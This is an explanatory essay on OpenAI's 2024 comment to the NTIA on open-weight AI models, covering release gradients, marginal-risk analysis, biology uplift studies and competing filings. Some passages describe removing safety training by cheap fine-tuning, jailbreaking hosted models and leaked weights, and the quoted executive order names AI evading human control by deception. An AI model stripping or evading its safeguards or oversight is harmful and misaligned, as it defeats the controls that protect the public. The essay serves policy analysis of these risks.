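# OpenAI's 2024 comment to the NTIA on open-weight models and the gradient of release

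## The 2024 consultation and the gradient of release

On 27 March 2024, OpenAI responded to a request for comment on powerful AI models that anyone can download. The request came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Department of Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. OpenAI (2024) supported both publishing models for download and offering them as a service on the developer's own machines. It asked developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risk before releasing them either way, but did not propose a legal ban.

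By 2024, developers had spent five years arguing about how much of a model to release, to whom and how fast. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one whose every component is public. NTIA used the term "gradient" in its request for comment. OpenAI's comment does not use the term, but it is about the same choice.

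### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a prompt, a computer runs it through a series of calculations with those numbers. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a huge number of examples, while a program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. The weights therefore hold what the model has learned, and they are expensive to produce. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) priced at about $6 million at the cloud rates of the time. Once the weights exist, they can be copied like any other file, at almost no cost.

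An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and people can use the model only through a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send it inputs and receive its outputs.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new data. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language, but it can also remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, such changes usually take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and whoever removes the safeguards can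 pass the altered model on. Users can also get around a hosted model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and some developers offer fine-tuning through the API. But a host can screen the requests and the fine-tuning data, whereas nobody screens them when people run the model on their own computers.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A hospital or a bank may want this, because it can run the model on its own machines and never send patient or customer data to another company. But the developer has no usage logs to study and no account to close when someone uses the model for fraud. Kapoor and colleagues point out a partial exception. Some companies specialise in running open-weight models for paying customers, and since those companies know which models they run, a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

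The release of a model's weights is permanent. A developer can remove them from Hugging Face, the most popular website for sharing models, but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

The benefits of open weights come from the same properties as the risks. One group of researchers needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic posts. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model to remain available, but companies regularly retire their hosted models. A measure that restored developers' control over published weights would remove some of these benefits.

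### Why the NTIA asked

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 directed the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA and with advice from the State Department, to ask the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. NTIA then had to report to the president on the risks and benefits of such models and recommend policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. NTIA had completed this work by then.

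The order's definition, which the Federal Register (2023) prints in full, sets several conditions. The model must have learned from broad data, and such models generally do so by self-supervision, that is, by predicting parts of the data from other parts without human labels. It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters (for present purposes, weights) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone must be able to make it so by easy modification. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

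- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight by deception or concealment.

A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards. Together with the wording about easy modification, this means the definition is based on the model's underlying capability, which someone with a downloaded copy and the resources to fine-tune it could reach despite the safeguards. The minimum size requirement is the weaker part of the definition. NTIA later acknowledged that many highly capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside the order's scope, and that newer small models can match older large ones.

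NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 21 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to respond. OpenAI and Google both dated their responses on the last day. In April, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments.

The request contained about forty questions. NTIA asked how long it takes an open-weight model to match a closed one, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already been released. It also asked how the risks of open-weight models compare with those of closed models, other software and other sources of information. Near the end, it asked what procedure a government or company might use to decide on "an appropriate degree of availability" for a model. The word "degree" implies that there are more choices than open and closed.

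### The six levels

Solaiman built the gradient from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, and placed each one according to how its developer first released it.

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use or inspect the model, and outsiders may not even know that it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher, but only DeepMind could study it.
- Gradual or staged release: the developer widens access in steps, and between them watches for abuse and studies possible harms. OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months in 2019, is the standard example, and OpenAI described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).
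- Hosted access: people use the model through a website or an app, and can do little beyond typing something in and looking at what comes back. The image generator Midjourney works like this.
- Cloud-based or API access: outside programmers build on the model and can sometimes fine-tune it, but on servers where the owner can track users and cap the number of requests. OpenAI first released GPT-3 this way.
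- Downloadable: the weights are out, but the developer keeps back other components, such as the training data. Meta's OPT-175B sits here. Outside research becomes much easier, and so does disabling a content filter, although the largest models need hardware that few people own.
- Fully open: the weights, code, training data and documentation are all public. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, released its GPT-J model together with the dataset behind it.

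The further down the list a release falls, the better outsiders can audit and study the model, and the less the developer can do about misuse. Solaiman also objects that keeping models closed concentrates power in the few companies rich enough to build them.

A developer who offers hosted, API or downloadable access also decides whether to admit everyone or only approved users. Solaiman calls this restriction gating. It works far better on a server, where the developer can revoke an account, than for downloads, which approved users can quietly share. Staged plans can fail for a similar reason. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

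*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) offers a theory of the middle of the gradient. It proposes that developers treat an AI system not only as information to publish or withhold, but also as a tool that people can use without full access to it. Under structured access, the developer limits what users may do with the system and prevents them from bypassing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought this worked best through cloud services, because software on a user's own machine is hard to protect from that user.

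The steps in this gradient are uneven, although the word suggests otherwise. Staged release is a timetable rather than a lasting level of access, and GPT-2, which went through it, can now be downloaded. More importantly, a developer can restrict or end access to a hosted model by changing the terms, adding a filter or switching the model off, but can't do so once people have downloaded the weights. Kapoor and colleagues know the gradient well but still sort models into open and closed, a dichotomy they call "reductive, but useful", because many of the risks that people attribute to open models begin when the weights become downloadable.

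### Agreement on the gradient, disagreement on who decides

Hardly any of this was controversial in the consultation. NTIA's request referred to "gradients of 'openness'" and cited Solaiman. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) recommended thinking in terms of a "gradient of access" and also cited Solaiman, but its levels were slightly different. Google treated staged release as a method, left it out of its descriptions of the levels, and added a level for weights that go only to vetted researchers. Meta (2024), the largest company then publishing the weights of its main language models, called openness a spectrum and quoted Hugging Face on the "gradient of openness". Hugging Face (2024) pointed out that even when weights are available to everyone, people without the computers or skills to run them can't use them, so a well-resourced API may reach more people than a download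 does.

Some commenters also saw release as a spectrum and based a warning on that view. The Abundance Institute (2024), a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, took NTIA's questions as a sign that the agency meant to divide the spectrum into two or more categories and judge the risk of each differently.

The commenters disagreed about who should choose a model's place on the gradient, and on what evidence. Meta wanted developers to keep making that choice for each component of their models, and granted that some models should stay closed. It had withheld Audiobox, a sound generator that could imitate voices. Google observed that there were no agreed criteria for deciding how open a model should be, and wanted them written with governments and civil society, "not by labs alone". Hugging Face likewise found no standard for weighing the risks against the benefits.

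### Marginal risk

The closest thing to a shared test was marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues had set out in February 2024, a month before the deadline. They define it as how much open-weight models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow.

An open-weight model might give someone information about a virus that could cause a pandemic. If a search engine finds the same facts in a few minutes, the open model adds almost no risk. If the search fails but a hosted model gives the same answer, perhaps after a jailbreak, publishing the weights still adds little. The marginal risk is large only where the open model provides real help that the search engine cannot and the hosted model reliably refuses to give.

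To assess a given kind of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues ask the analyst to work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Produce evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

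They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They note that the six may still be right, but are not enough on their own to show that open models had made things worse.

The test does not always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals, the results had already hurt people, and good defences were hard to think of. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, but that judgement was about the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

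Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it cannot weigh benefits against risks and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. When NTIA adopted marginal risk for its July report, it added a comparison with open-weight models already in circulation, since no policy can recall them. But this baseline rises with every release, so each dangerous model adds less risk than the one before. NTIA guarded against abuse of this by writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

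## What OpenAI argued

OpenAI began its 2024 comment by describing how it had published the weights of some models and sold hosted access to others. It used this history to support the testing rule it proposed later in the comment.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new in 2019. OpenAI thought the model would be useful, but feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It had built four versions of different sizes, and released the smallest first:

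- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May 2019: 355 million
- August 2019: 774 million
- November 2019: 1.5 billion

Between releases, four outside research groups studied how people might misuse GPT-2, what biases it had and how well its writing could pass for a person's. OpenAI watched online forums for plans to misuse the model. In the comment, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no significant misuse and that this gave it the confidence to publish the full model.

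OpenAI's 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, complicates this account. It acknowledged that holding back the largest version no longer offered much protection, because motivated people could rebuild it from what was already public, and one group of students had published a similar model. It also warned that OpenAI's monitoring covered public forums, where the company could observe amateurs but not governments or sophisticated criminals. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study the model, but it is weak evidence that nobody dangerous wanted the model.

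In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product, and did not release the weights. The comment repeats two of the reasons OpenAI gave at the time, that selling access helped to pay for research and that a host could respond to misuse by restricting access. In its original announcement, OpenAI (2020) also argued that GPT-3 was so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used the weights anyway, a reason the comment leaves out. OpenAI started with a private trial, reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and treated tools that let people generate unlimited text on any subject as especially easy to abuse.

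OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some models. The comment mentions CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. But OpenAI did not release the weights of its main language models, including GPT-4. The comment also says that open weights have helped academics study the insides of models, let people run models on their own devices and allowed creative modifications.

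### The hackers OpenAI cut off

OpenAI's main evidence for hosting was only six weeks old. On 14 February 2024 it announced that, working with Microsoft, it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups with links to governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists what they had used its models for:

- Charcoal Typhoon, linked to China, researched companies and security tools, debugged code and wrote text that was probably for phishing, that is, for tricking people into giving up passwords or access.
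- Salmon Typhoon, also linked to China, translated technical papers, looked up public information about intelligence agencies and researched common ways to hide programs running on a computer.
- Crimson Sandstorm, linked to Iran, got help with app and web development, wrote phishing emails and researched how malware avoids detection.
- Emerald Sleet, linked to North Korea, looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, read up on publicly known software flaws and drafted phishing text.
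- Forest Blizzard, linked to Russia, researched satellite communications and radar imaging, and got help with simple scripts.

In the comment, OpenAI argued that it could not have disrupted these groups if it had published the weights, because they could have run the models on their own hardware. That is correct, but it doesn't show that hosting prevented much harm. OpenAI had itself found that GPT-4 gave hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. Microsoft wrote in its companion report, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), that neither company had yet seen particularly novel attacks result from this use. Judged by marginal risk, an open GPT-4 would have added little to what these groups could already do.

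The episode is better evidence that a host can find out who is using its model and for what, but even here OpenAI had help from Microsoft, which was already tracking the groups' computers and accounts, spotted their activity and passed the information on. A host without such a partner might have assumed that a request to fix a script or translate a paper was ordinary work.

### Which models a developer should test

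OpenAI concluded from this history that open weights and hosted products were both useful, and that the best American AI industry would include both. It wanted developers to release more capable models gradually and learn from how people used them, since no laboratory test can predict every use. It thought the evidence could neither rule out catastrophic risks nor show that they were imminent, so it proposed measuring these risks for each model.

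OpenAI proposed a rule for highly capable models that cost "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create. Developers should assess whether such a model could cause a catastrophe. If the risk is high, they should put suitable protections in place before release, whether they plan to publish the weights or offer the model through an API. OpenAI did not think developers of cheaper models should be expected to do these assessments.

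OpenAI had two reasons for drawing the line by cost. First, it expected the most expensive models to be the most capable, and therefore the most likely to be dangerous. On the evidence of early 2024, it thought cheaper models were much less likely to pose catastrophic risks, even allowing for probable advances in fine-tuning. Second, it feared that the cost of testing would discourage small developers from trying new things. A $1 million assessment would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $200 million model, but 20 per cent to the cost of a $5 million one.

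A cost threshold is easy to state, and developers can tell roughly whether a model will cross it before they start training. Llama 2, which cost about $6 million, would have fallen far below it. But OpenAI didn't specify which costs count. A company that included salaries, data and failed experiments along with the final training run could reach a very different figure. More importantly, the threshold uses cost as a proxy for capability, so it works only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive.

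### The same test, with different results

To show what an assessment might look like, OpenAI pointed to its own policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The policy covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. Catastrophic risk, for this purpose, means a risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI rates a model in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. For CBRN threats, the levels mean roughly the following:

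- Low: the model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- Medium: it gives existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat.
- High: it gives such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university biology course, or it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat.
- Critical: it would let anyone create a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or, when connected to equipment, do all the engineering of a threat without human help.

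OpenAI called these thresholds speculative. It rates each model without safeguards and then with them, and may deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards is Medium or lower in every category.

In the comment, OpenAI argued that developers releasing open weights should also test a reasonable range of ways a malicious user could modify the model, including fine-tuning. It added that these developers may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards, the protections outside the model itself, because someone with the weights can often remove them.

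To illustrate the second addition, suppose a company trains a model that can guide a student with one biology course through making a known biological weapon. Without safeguards, the model rates High. The company wants to host it, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters every question and answer, monitors for suspicious accounts and limits the advanced biology features to vetted laboratories. If repeated tests show that the student can no longer get meaningful help, the rating falls to Medium or lower, and the company may release the model.

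If the company published the weights of the same model, a malicious user could download them, run them without the filter and fine-tune away the refusals. The company would have no accounts to watch and no way to check who is a biologist. If none of its safeguards survived, the second rating would be High, the same as the first, and the company couldn't release the model.

Some protections might still work after the weights are released. The framework mentions removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge and there is no filter to switch off. Under OpenAI's first addition, though, the developer would have to check whether an attacker could teach the model that material by fine-tuning.

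OpenAI's rule is therefore neutral about how developers test, but not about what they may release afterwards. In March 2024 OpenAI thought this had "limited consequences", because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. But in June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology (Fortune, 2025). By then OpenAI had also rewritten the deployment rule in its *Preparedness Framework*. The newer version allows it to deploy a model with High capability once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. It no longer requires a Medium rating, but a developer still needs safeguards that keep working, which are hard to provide with open weights.

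### Preparing society instead of the model

When an open-weight model poses severe risks that its developer cannot reduce by changing the model, OpenAI thought that making society better able to withstand misuse might allow a safer release. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could get early access to a model that is good at hacking and use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. Companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more carefully for dangerous sequences, and public health systems could get better at detecting new outbreaks.

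OpenAI also thought that societies would need these defences whatever any one company released. As algorithms spread and computing power becomes more available, including in countries that the United States regards as rivals, abilities that only a few companies have today will eventually reach many more people. On this view, keeping a model closed mostly delays their spread.

OpenAI argued that a developer that finds a severe risk in its model should warn people early. It might notify infrastructure providers or offer the model only through a limited API at first. OpenAI compared this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher who discovers a software flaw keeps it secret so that defenders can fix it before criminals learn of it.

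The comparison works best for cyberattacks, where the early warning may concern flaws that somebody can patch. It is weaker for biology because no single company can fix weak DNA screening. Many manufacturers in many countries would have to change how they work, and a customer could look for one that had not. OpenAI also did not propose how long a developer should wait or how anyone would know that the defences were good enough, so a developer could wait for years, or publish after a month and claim that the warning was sufficient.

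### How risky was GPT-4 in biology?

The comment cites one experiment to support OpenAI's view that the models of early 2024 were not especially dangerous. According to the comment, OpenAI's study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 "poses no significant marginal risk" in helping people create biological threats, but the study's own conclusion is more cautious.

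The researchers recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

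On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction sets a stricter standard for each result because running many tests will probably produce a few seemingly significant results by chance. The researchers added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had looked only at total accuracy.

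With so few people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects, so a result that was not significant doesn't show that there was no effect. The researchers warned that the usual statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, whereas a missed danger may be much worse. They concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", and that the version without refusals might help experts find information about biological threats. They also did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. The phrase "no significant marginal risk" makes these uncertain findings sound reassuring.

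Another problem with applying the result to open weights is that only the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. The study therefore did not test beginners using a model without refusals, which an open-weight release could make available to anyone. Participants also worked alone, for at most five hours, and without GPT-4's browsing and data analysis tools.

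The researchers had one good reason to doubt that GPT-4 was very dangerous. They found detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice online more easily than they had expected, yet biological terrorism remains rare. Access to a laboratory and skill in using it are probably the bigger obstacles, and a written test cannot measure how much a model helps with those.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other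 76 the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off, so the participants faced fewer barriers than ordinary users of the hosted models.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

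But the people with AI got further in most of the work. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They had expected many more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

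This trial supports OpenAI's 2024 judgement about GPT-4 better than the study OpenAI cited does. Few beginners completed the work, even with much stronger models more than a year later and more time to use them. But the trial cannot support the same judgement about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case even for 2025, since specialised biology models, better tools and more skilled users could all increase the effect. The trial also included no experts, the group that gained most in OpenAI's study.

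### Who checks the developer

OpenAI asked the government to help improve the science of testing, for example by bringing together experts on hacking, infrastructure and AI to agree on which threats matter most. It praised the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, and wanted policy to stay flexible because the arguments about open weights had kept changing since GPT-2. It did not ask the government to require licences for training or publishing large models, ban any kind of release, or penalise developers who skip the assessment.

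OpenAI also did not propose anyone to judge whether a developer's assessment was sound. Under its own framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can overrule the decision. Independent auditors check the tests, but the advisory group, the executives or the board decide when they do so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the 2023 policy was better than expected, but vague in several places and dependent on people "honoring its spirit" rather than gaming the measurements.

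If a company assesses a hosted model poorly, it can still correct the mistake after release, but with open weights the assessment is its last chance to do so. OpenAI's reasoning about removable safeguards therefore supports outside review more strongly for open releases than for hosted ones, though the comment doesn't ask for outside review of either.

### The question of self-interest

OpenAI acknowledged in the comment that it earns money from hosted models, and quoted its 2020 explanation that "commercializing the technology helps us pay for" its research, safety and policy work. It also pointed out that companies publish weights for business reasons, such as building a brand, recruiting staff and attracting outside developers.

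OpenAI's proposed rule suits its business. If a model rates High, OpenAI can host it with added safeguards and sell access, but a competitor that publishes weights may have to withhold the same model. In April 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release an open-weight language model, the commentator Rao told Fortune (2025) that the company was "talking out of both sides" by calling open models dangerous while courting the people who build with them. Fortune added that OpenAI could not afford to release an open model that competed with its paid ones. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) extended the charge to the big American laboratories, which were warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threatened their business.

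OpenAI's self-interest doesn't make its argument about safeguards wrong, since people can remove a filter from a model they have downloaded. Self-interest matters more for the parts of the proposal that depend on judgement, such as where to set the cost threshold and whether a model has fallen from High to Medium. OpenAI would leave those decisions to developers, including itself.

OpenAI's later conduct also complicates the claim that it was trying to suppress open competitors. It released open-weight language models again in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

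## The other filings and the NTIA's answer

OpenAI wanted developers to test their most expensive models before release, but did not ask the government to ban any kind of release. Meta and Databricks defended open weights more strongly than OpenAI did, while two AI safety groups wanted to keep the weights of dangerous models from the public. In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government impose no restrictions for now, but prepare to impose them.

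### Meta's case for openness

Meta argued that publishing a model makes it safer, because many more people can look for its faults. For example, researchers found ways to trick Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering false information, and Meta then made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to them. After releasing Llama 2, Meta received dozens of bug reports and suggestions, some of which led to changes in the next generation of models. In Meta's view, a company with a closed model has to rely on its own experts for this work.

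These fixes do more for the next model than for the one already released. Meta acknowledged that it can't patch a published model like ordinary software, but argued that malicious people who find a flaw in a hosted model are unlikely to report it, so the host has to discover it alone. But they have no reason to report flaws in open-weight models either. Meta also listed Heartbleed among the security flaws that the open-source community had found and fixed. Heartbleed was in open-source software and went unreported for about two years, so publishing something doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it carefully.

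Meta also thought that closed models create an "illusion of security", because their weights can get out through poor security, dishonest employees or attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers. Earlier that month, US authorities had arrested a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Meta argued that if someone steals a closed model, only its developer knows enough to limit the harm, since nobody else has been able to study it.

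Meta's experience supports part of this. The company first gave the original Llama model only to researchers, but the weights leaked online in March 2023, and the NTIA cites the case. However, the risk of theft is a reason to protect weights better as well as a reason not to rely on secrecy. A thief may also keep a stolen model private, whereas publishing the weights makes them available to everyone at once.

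Meta's third argument was about competition between countries. Asked which risks were most severe, Meta named the risk that the United States would restrict open models while other countries kept supporting them. It pointed to strong models from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China and from the United Arab Emirates, and warned that such models could become the global norm and might not reflect American values. It compared this with 5G mobile networks, where unclear US rules about working with the Chinese company Huawei had discouraged American companies from helping set technical standards.

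The NTIA agreed that open American models could spread American technology and norms, but thought they could also help rivals. It quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which reported that leading Chinese labs had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models that performed about as well. A country that downloads a finished model also avoids much of the spending on chips needed to train one, which weakens US export controls on those chips.

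### How far Meta was from OpenAI

Meta did not want every model to be open. It thought a developer might first give a highly advanced model to researchers, so they could study and reduce its risks. It had withheld the sound generator Audiobox and a model that reconstructs what people are seeing from their brain activity. It also acknowledged that publishing a model may not make business sense, since training the next generation of large language models could soon cost more than $1 billion.

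Like OpenAI, Meta wanted developers to assess risks and the government to improve the tests for them. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, to develop common evaluations and risk thresholds. These would help Meta decide "how and whether" to release certain models. Meta also wanted a federal AI law based on such standards, so that developers would not face different rules in different states.

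The two companies disagreed more about safety after release, where OpenAI's argument was stronger. OpenAI thought that open-weight developers may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards, because users can remove them. Meta had published safeguards, including a filter called Llama Guard, and its licence prohibited harmful uses. But people who run Llama themselves can leave the filter off, and criminals can ignore the licence. According to research the NTIA cites, removing the safety training from one version of Llama 2 cost less than $200 and left its performance intact.

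### Opposition to any restriction

Databricks sells data and AI software and has its own open model, DBRX. In a passage that NTIA quotes, it argued that open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level", meaning for the most capable models, because the benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks. It thought a ban was the greater danger because a ban would hold back productivity, science and competition, and make AI less transparent.

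The weakness of this argument is that it applies a judgement about existing models to models not yet built. NTIA noted that most capabilities research examined models already released and provided relatively little information about the risks of future releases.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, also opposed restrictions because it thought they would make the United States less competitive without reducing the risks. It wanted policymakers to learn from past arguments over encryption. Meta also compared open-weight models to encryption, noting that the government once limited exports of encryption in web browsers and later reversed many of the limits. The comparison is weaker for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it.

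Some opponents raised a First Amendment objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, warned that the amendment's protection of free speech might limit what the government could do about open models. The Abundance Institute argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as software does, so people have a protected interest in publishing them. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in April 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights. NTIA left the question to the courts. It expected fewer legal challenges to a restriction based on a model's capabilities, such as evading human control, than to one based on expression.

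### Keeping dangerous weights private

In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, recommended better ways to monitor AI and forecast when highly capable systems might arrive. It also recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

The second recommendation depends on the first. Nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction has to be in place before a dangerous model comes out. The government must therefore know roughly when to expect such a model and how to recognise it. It will block useful models if its forecasts overstate the risk, and act too late if they understate it. The proposal is narrower than a ban on open weights, because developers could still publish models that are not high-risk.

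The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, wanted a stricter test, under which developers would release weights only if they could be confident that this would not cause significant harm. Its main concern was setting a good precedent for future systems. It believed that researchers understood too little about how AI models work inside, and that the best ways of reducing the risks were far from adequate for the powerful systems to come.

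Under this test, uncertainty is a reason to keep the weights private. GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence, telling NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. MIRI's test protects better against a rare disaster, but a strict reading could keep many useful models closed, because a developer can almost never be confident that nobody will misuse a capable model.

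NTIA also heard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 had called for a pause on training the most powerful models. NTIA quoted its view that systems described as open offer different amounts of access, with different benefits and risks.

### Waiting, or releasing in steps

Several commenters wanted more caution than Meta did but didn't ask for an immediate ban. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics and biological threats, asked the government to prepare export controls for open models with dangerous biological abilities, but not to impose them yet.

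Its filing, which NTIA quoted, discussed Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a type of virus that infects humans. The center used the case, which it did not present as an attack, to argue that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final". This is a problem for OpenAI's hope that some protections, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, could survive an open release, because other people can fine-tune the model on similar material.

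The center also pointed out that no published study had measured how much a model deliberately trained on virology papers would help someone make a biological weapon. Studies of general chatbots could not measure this effect.

Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk, proposed that developers first give people access without the weights, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a long enough period and they were confident they could manage the risks. This resembles what OpenAI did with GPT-2, except that OpenAI published the weights of smaller versions along the way. Barrett's plan would reveal problems that ordinary users run into, but it is less useful against attacks that need the weights, since nobody can try those attacks during the first stage.

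The research organisation RAND thought structured access could keep many of the benefits of open weights with less risk, by letting researchers and small businesses use a flexible API instead of downloading the model. But RAND also thought that published weights helped safety research and competition, and that anyone trying to control them should consider which foreign developers could build equally good models.

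Structured access also costs money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told NTIA that many academic scientists who make biological models lack the time, funding and equipment to run an API. A rule requiring structured access could therefore stop a university laboratory from sharing its work, even if OpenAI could follow it easily.

Microsoft and Google were closer to the middle. Microsoft wanted risk assessments to compare open weights with existing systems, and warned that some protections would fail even when developers took every reasonable precaution. Google called the benefits of open models profound, but saw a risk that their use would accelerate harms such as faked images, disinformation and malicious services.

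The table compares four of the positions.

| Filing | Who decides on release | What calls for caution | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The developer | Tests show that a very expensive model could cause a catastrophe | Improve the science of testing |
| Meta | The developer | The developer's own assessment of each model | Set common tests and thresholds, and avoid restrictions |
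| CAIP | The government, for high-risk models | The model is high-risk | Forecast dangerous models and keep their weights private |
| Johns Hopkins | The developer, for now | The model has dangerous biological abilities | Prepare export controls but not impose them yet |

### What the NTIA recommended

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring models while building the ability to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be warranted.

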